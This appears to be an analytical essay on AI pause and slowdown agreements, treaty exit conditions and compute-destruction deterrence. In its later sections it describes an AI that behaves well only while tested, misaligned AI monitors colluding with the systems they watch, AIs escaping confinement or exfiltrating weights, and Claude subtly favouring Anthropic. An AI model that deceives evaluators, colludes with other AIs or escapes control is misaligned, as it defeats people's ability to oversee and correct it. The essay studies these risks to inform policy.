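Such rules are harder to enforce than a complete halt, because inspectors have to check that each company uses only its permitted share of compute. That share is smaller after a longer pause. After a five-year pause, a company could work at its original speed with about 0.05% of its compute. If it secretly used 1%, it would do research about 4.5 times as fast as the rules allowed.

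Customers may also object. In one of Gan's plans, the company spends a year entirely on safety research, then restarts at the original speed while still putting all its spare compute into safety research. Customers get nothing until the takeoff period ends in month 30, and they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. A government could give them some of the spare compute, but that would slow safety research.

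### Deciding when to lift the limits

Governments that agree on a pause could still disagree about when to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions for relaxing a treaty that caps training compute. Relaxing it would mean raising the cap, probably in several steps. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some outsiders could still develop frontier AI, and that the main penalty for cheating is damage to a country's reputation.

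Finke uses his own judgement to rate each condition on four standards. Accuracy is how well the condition reflects whether the danger has been dealt with, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is how easily everyone can agree that it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves a country to change its mind. Precedent is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

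| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
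| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A treaty with no condition for ending would normally end only if every party agreed, so it could continue after the danger had passed. Finke rates the precedent for this as low in his text but medium in his table. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. It also encourages overhang, because companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last years preparing to restart.

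Some treaties let a country withdraw if it says extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many countries still don't recognise its withdrawal. In an AI agreement, such a clause would make joining less risky but would also let countries leave for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

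A period without incidents is only weak evidence that limits on AI can safely be lifted, because today's AI can be harmless in use even if a much stronger system would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident. A single global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, but states may never create one. If lifting the limits depended on that project, any country whose membership was essential could keep them in place by refusing to join.

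Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition Finke rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the danger, but a government might not accept their answer. They could also set technical goals, such as mathematical proof that a system is safe, a complete explanation of how it produces its outputs, or strong resistance to misuse.

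One of Finke's examples shows how a technical test could mislead. Testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the smaller test could have raised the limit too soon.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which countries agreed to study the ozone problem before they agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol, but Finke would impose limits on AI from the beginning.

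This plan lets members postpone the hardest question, but it sets a date by which they must settle it. If they agreed on neither conditions nor an extension, the treaty would presumably lapse when the overhang was largest. It would be better for the existing limits to continue by default, though governments that feared being trapped by another member's veto would be less willing to sign.

Members could also withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, and he wants members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. But in the restart calculation, a three-year pause at the Automated Coder leaves a takeoff period of only 3.6 months, so a country that left at that stage could complete it in less time than the notice had lasted.

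Naval limits were less exposed to this problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the size of warships, allowed no withdrawal for about 14 years, and required two years' notice. It ended after Japan gave notice, but battleships take years to build, so the other navies had time to respond. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

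### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A deliberately lets compute grow while governments restrict new algorithms. More compute lets developers run very large models that reason in readable text, which are probably easier to supervise than smaller models that reason in internal codes people can't read. But the same chips would make a race much faster if the deal collapsed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares this to building with flammable material in the path of a fire.

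In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to Forethought, the AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, runs about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule implies a smaller speedup, with the explosion taking about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

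The overhang also includes algorithms. Because companies would have to publish even the methods that governments forbid, a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them almost immediately.

Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, so it places American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to Forethought, the chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If China discovered that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China's. Unlike a general threat of sabotage, this arrangement places each side's chips within the other's reach before any crisis begins.

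For the threat to work, each side must detect a breach very quickly. If an intelligence explosion takes a day, inspectors who need a week will be too late. Even in a slower explosion, the violator could copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost its data centres. It might also have millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. Forethought suggests that all AI systems should have safeguards against helping to find such weaknesses, although the people who improve the equipment also need to study them.

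Destroying the chips could also take too long if the violator had secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or had troops ready to defend its data centres. Keeping its forces away from the data centres would help. A third power catching up would complicate the arrangement. For example, if Europe put half of its data centres near China and half near the United States, neither country could destroy all of Europe's compute alone, so each would have to trust its main rival to help stop a European breach.

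Forethought worries most about whether a country would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centres if the rival broke the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first expects retaliation. Here, the prospect of retaliation would discourage the country enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, the United States could destroy China's in return. China might prefer to keep its chips and join the race.

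The stored chips would give China another reason to hesitate. In Plan A, both countries keep some older chips in storage where the other can't destroy them. By 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's active AI compute and China 20%, but the United States would own 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. If China carried out the threat, leaving only the stored chips, an American advantage of less than two to one would become ten to one.

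The damage would also go far beyond data centres. To stop a violator from quickly rebuilding, a rival would have to destroy the violator's chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, which by then might account for most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to loosen export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

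Forethought suggests that a highly reliable AI could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone could check it. This arrangement would also put an AI in charge of a safeguard meant to keep AI under control.

These problems matter less to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly end in disaster. If a race already has a 99% chance of killing everyone, as in one of Forethought's examples, making it 100 times faster can't make it much more dangerous. But if the risk without a deal is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Forethought remains sympathetic to the plan and thinks the benefits of more compute might outweigh this risk.

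### Whether limiting chips would be enough

The alternative to Plan A is to stop making AI chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way because it is easier to reverse. If the slowdown were stable but the new algorithms proved hard to make safe, governments could allow more chips later. Reversing Plan A would mean destroying very valuable data centres and factories, and their owners would resist.

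This works only if a shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms, and the evidence is mixed. About half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's study came from experiments so small that a cap on chips would hardly affect similar ones. But the study doesn't measure how much each innovation improved the models, so the other half could account for most of the progress. A cap could also slow the larger experiments that show which ideas still work in big models.

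One participant in the debate over Plan A estimates that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Others expect the decisive breakthrough to come from research on very small models and to run on modest hardware. If they are right, limits on chips would delay AI progress much less. Supporting either claim would require evidence from training the same methods at many scales.

If most algorithms need a lot of compute to be useful, secret projects are less of a worry because they have few chips. But overhang would still be a problem under Plan A, because a country that openly broke the deal would have both the forbidden algorithms and enough compute to benefit from them. Capping chips would reduce this danger even if researchers kept discovering new methods.

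Some critics of Plan A would go further and dismantle the chip industry, including the machines that make advanced chips. Rebuilding it would take years, so a failed agreement could not lead immediately to a very fast race. A defender of Plan A calls this plausibly as good as Plan A but worries about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up its large data centres, while it would give a country little advantage over rivals that still had vast legal ones.

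## How much time each arrangement leaves to make AI controllable

A slowdown makes AI safer only if developers use it to learn how to control the systems they build next. The time they have for this depends largely on who cooperates. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, drew up Plans A to D, which link each level of political will to address the danger with the time a developer can spend on safety and the risk of an AI takeover. The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for its own plans, which it defines mainly by how the United States deals with China.

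### The plans and their stated risks

Kokotajlo describes the project's plans in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan D, the default, companies automate AI research as fast as they can, and the government helps them put AI in charge of weapons and robot factories. Under Plan C, the United States gives up part of its lead to adopt safety rules but keeps them mild enough to stay ahead of China. Plan B adds attempts to slow China down, perhaps by sabotage. Plan A is the verified deal with China, under which he puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15%. Plan S shuts down the development of new AI.

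The United States could try to negotiate before falling back on Plan B, C or D. In the project's short scenarios for those plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan C could slow development by only a few months. In its post on national rules, the AI Futures Project allows for about a year, because it counts the time China would take to catch up instead of the current American lead.

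| Arrangement | Extra time | Who must cooperate | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, as in Plan D | None | Nobody | 75% chance of AI takeover |
| National risk cap that keeps the US ahead | About a year at most | The US government and its AI companies | About 40% chance of AI takeover |
| Verified deal (Plan A) | About ten years | The US and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain | About 15% chance of total catastrophe |

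The first two risks come from a worked example, and all three are judgements. If they are comparable, the risk falls by 35 percentage points with the first year of delay and by another 25 over the next nine, or less than 3 points a year. A 35-point drop is a lot to expect from a single year, especially since Kokotajlo thinks making AI safe will probably take longer. Some of that drop may come from companies behaving better rather than from the extra time, because they can also meet a risk cap without slowing down.

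Plan A provides ten years only if the deal survives. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who speaks for the project's staff puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by 2040 at about 50%. If the 15% risk includes those cases, at most 30% of failed deals can lead to catastrophe, since half of 30% is 15%. That seems low. Plan A would have both countries destroy the chips they had built since the deal, but this would only return them to something like the original race, which carries a 75% risk in the project's example. Either the project expects most failures to be late or mild, or the 15% applies only if the deal holds.

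### Estimates from people who start elsewhere

Mowshowitz counts Greenblatt among the forecasters behind Plan A, so Greenblatt's plans are not an independent check on the project's numbers. These forecasters broadly expect AI to automate its own development soon, and expect this to be dangerous unless developers take great care. Gan's calculations don't test these views either, because he fitted his models to the project's example.

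Few people outside this circle have estimated how the risk differs between arrangements. The closest comparison is a survey by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts expected pragmatic countermeasures to lower the chance of a catastrophe caused by competition from 16.6% to below 10%. That is a cut of at least 40%, similar to the 47% cut from the national risk cap. But the experts started from a much lower risk, rated a broader kind of catastrophe and did not consider a slowdown in particular.

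Other estimates cover the danger as a whole. The median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) put it at about 0.4%. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A puts the chance of extinction or a complete loss of control at 98% if the leading companies keep advancing roughly as they have. The commenter thinks supervising this research, however openly, would hardly help, and wants governments to stop the research.

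People with very low or very high estimates of the risk from AI can both reject Plan A. Someone who puts the risk at 3% can gain at most three percentage points from any policy, while someone who puts it at 98% may see a supervised race as almost as deadly as an unsupervised one. Plan A appeals most to people who think AI would be hard to control within a year but could be made controllable in ten. Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the plan but wants people to take it seriously, accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan.

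### What developers could do with the time

Companies can often fix a failure quickly once they have seen it, as OpenAI did when it changed its defences after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours that the most serious failures may stay hidden. A capable AI with the wrong goals could recognise that it is being tested and behave well until its developers can no longer stop it. Researchers would therefore need methods that don't depend on seeing a failure first.

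He also expects companies to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to repeat some training runs with a different design. Four three-month halts would use up the whole year that national limits might provide. Safety measures can also slow each training run.

Plan A devotes most of its time to getting help from AI systems just below the dangerous level. Developers would first confine AIs about as capable as top human experts, then train them to be honest and cooperative, and finally set vast numbers of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that ten years of human research alone would be enough. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people might succeed in a few years. In theory, they would do 100 billion researcher-years of work each year, but experiments would still take time and people would still have to check the conclusions.

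Developers would have to rely on these systems before they knew how to align them. Astral Codex Ten describes how Plan A would keep the systems confined. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Developers would also test the defences with deliberately misaligned models. The data centres' network connections would be so slow that copying out an AI's weights would take decades.

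That last measure would be very restrictive. For it to take 20 years to copy a hypothetical one-terabyte model out of a site, all outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 1,600 bytes a second, which is fewer than 300 words of text per second. A closed research site could perhaps work within that limit, but a site whose AIs did white-collar jobs for millions of customers could not.

Critics doubt that such confinement would last. One reader in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that a million AIs as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape any political control and produce superintelligence within a few years. A commenter speaking for the project replies that all research on legal chips would be public and tightly regulated, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. This is a good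 answer to the worry about secret human projects, but it is less convincing about the AIs themselves, because if the monitoring systems were also misaligned, they might cooperate with the systems they were meant to watch. Using monitors from several companies would make that less likely only if the monitors had different faults.

More time also lets companies improve their security, and some precautions would stop both an escaping AI and a thief. For example, guards who search everyone for storage devices on the way out of a data centre make it harder for a spy to steal the weights. These precautions also affect how long a slowdown can last, because a single theft could wipe out the lead that made the slowdown possible.

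Institutions also need time because voters and officials still think at human speed, even when companies speed up research by running more AIs. Kokotajlo expects AI assistants to help people keep up somewhat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that society could solve only alignment before superintelligence and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. That could work for a problem that can be solved later, such as a disease, but not for a coup or a war during the takeoff period, or for deciding whose instructions the superintelligence should follow.

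### When waiting does not reduce the risk

Delay helps little if safety researchers can't make progress without stronger models. Kokotajlo's view implies that much of the time before expert-level AI would be worth less than the time after it, since he expects AI to do most of the safety work. The commenter who gave the 98% estimate disagrees, arguing that the most promising theoretical research needs hardly any compute and won't need much for decades. On that view, any delay helps, including one caused by a chip shortage, which would slow the companies but not the theorists. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has shown that either approach will produce an AI that people can control.

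Supporters of a very long delay also have to explain what would improve in the meantime. A contributor to Plan A who would rather slow AI by restricting chips thinks that restrictions alone could add 15 to 30 years. Another reader suggests using the decades to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo answers that most people are very unlikely to have such enhancements even 60 years from now, and that a few enhanced researchers might build superintelligence faster. A long delay could still help by leaving time for slower changes, such as better methods for detecting when an AI is lying.

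Waiting can also make people less safe if most of the danger comes from systems already in use. In Gan's model of racing companies, slowing down by a month prevents about four times as much hazard through learning as it adds through longer exposure to existing systems. If learning prevented less than about a quarter of the hazard he assumes, and nothing else changed, slowing down would increase the danger. Today's models are probably not dangerous enough for this to happen, and even the commenter with the 98% estimate would let companies keep running widely used ones. That could change if companies paused while much more capable systems were in use.

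The greatest weakness of a national slowdown is that less careful developers abroad may catch up. In Gan's two-country simulation, a national cap on risk could raise global risk for this reason. Slowing American companies by a year therefore doesn't always give the world an extra year to make AI controllable.

Companies may also spend the time on the wrong problems. The AI Futures Project warns that its risk cap rewards companies for keeping near-term danger low, which may not give them enough reason to do the long-term research that superintelligence would require. A company could stay under the cap for a year by monitoring its current models well, yet learn little about how to align their successors.

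Progress in safety can even encourage someone to launch a dangerous system. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles with AI than is rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a dictator would launch a superintelligence if the chance of disaster were below 30%. If research lowers the chance from 50% to 25%, the dictator stops waiting and takes a one-in-four risk with everyone's lives. An agreement that controls who may launch such a system would prevent this, but a delay used only for research would not.

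### What waiting costs

People who die during a delay miss whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist, and finds that from this standpoint even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

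His simplest model asks only whether launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, a launch does so when

(1 − *p*) × years of life with superintelligence > years of life without it

For example, if people could expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a launch would increase life expectancy at any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. One critic describes this as a deal that kills 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom replies that the model does not show that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, which his later models include.

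Those models also include safety progress over time, which makes it possible to compare launch dates. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off favors earlier dates. In many cases, Bostrom finds that the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy resembles Plan A, which pauses when AI reaches the level of top experts, but Plan A approaches that level slowly and stays there for about five years. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

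Someone willing to accept a high risk may still have reason to wait for a lower one. If a catastrophe would kill everyone and a safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive, then with the risks in the table, launching at full speed would save an expected 25% of the people alive today. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so waiting a year under the national cap would save about 60% (0.60 × 0.9925), and waiting ten years under Plan A would save about 79%. If the estimates are right, even someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore prefer the ten-year delay.

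If the danger is small, only a short wait is justified on this measure. Someone who thinks an immediate launch has a 3% chance of killing everyone should wait no more than about four years, even if waiting removed all the risk, because about 3% of today's population would have died by then. Bostrom and supporters of a long pause thus disagree partly about ethics and partly about how much a year of waiting reduces the risk.

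The ethical part is the person-affecting stance. If future generations count, extinction also prevents every life that would have come later, which can justify a long delay for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom sets that perspective aside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and its opening note says an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Readers on LessWrong object that people also care about their children's lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours waiting longer, though concern for ageing parents favours the opposite. He says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

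Delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that superintelligence might prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Astral Codex Ten argues that the risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, while the accumulated risk from other dangers rises, until further waiting does more harm than good. It estimates that this point is decades away rather than centuries. Better technology may set an earlier deadline. Once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's equipment, a few scattered computers would be enough to break an agreement, and governments might need authoritarian measures to find them.

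If superintelligence isn't close, a slowdown could deprive people of useful inventions without preventing a disaster. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that in this case his worries are mistaken and none of it matters much. A commenter objects that needlessly delaying those inventions would matter. The loss could be modest under Plan A, which still lets AI transform the economy. In the scenario, output grows by around 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, and by 2036 AI has taken so many jobs that only 8% of Americans are in paid work. But these growth figures come from the same forecast of rapid progress, so they can't reassure someone who rejects it.

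### Who controls the AI that results

An arrangement that leaves plenty of time for safety could still give a few people dangerous power. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power just below loss of control among his concerns about superintelligence. He fears that one to three companies could take over most jobs and choose their AIs' values in secret. Governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work and military service they no longer needed. A leader with an army of obedient robots could stage a coup without the agreement of human soldiers.

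A smaller kind of influence may already exist. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude whether to take a better-paid job or one the user cared about more. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job, and to find papers supporting that advice, when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The effect was not huge and is far less serious than a rigged election, but it suggests that a company's AI could favour the company's interests in millions of conversations without most users noticing.

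A national project that absorbed rival companies would remove the pressure to race at home, but it would also put the most powerful AI under a single chain of command. Barnett and Scher consider harmful lock-in more likely under an American national project than under private competition or a global halt. Private competition can also concentrate power if one company wins the race.

An agreement concentrates more power if it centralises AI itself than if it centralises only the limits on AI. Under the proposed MAGIC consortium, one institution would own all advanced AI, and whoever controlled that institution would have no equal. Plan A sets shared limits but leaves the AI with many companies, and the research they publish lets outsiders see what values they train into it. A slower pace also limits the concentration of power, because it prevents one company from pulling far ahead before anyone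 else can respond.

Spreading AI widely has its own dangers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios that vary the speed and centralisation of AI development, points out that open-weight models help prevent concentrated power but require strong defences against misuse. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders to handle most criminals, but not necessarily someone who makes a biological weapon, because a pathogen may be much easier to release than to stop. If more countries have powerful AI, there are also more governments that could break an agreement.

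Plan A eventually relies on AI to prevent both kinds of abuse. Around 2040 in the scenario, once researchers are very confident that their AIs are aligned, governments give those AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People still make everyday policy, but an AI can refuse an order to start a war or support a coup. If the researchers were wrong about the AIs' goals, this arrangement would not protect people from a would-be dictator, and people would already have given up the power they needed to correct the mistake.
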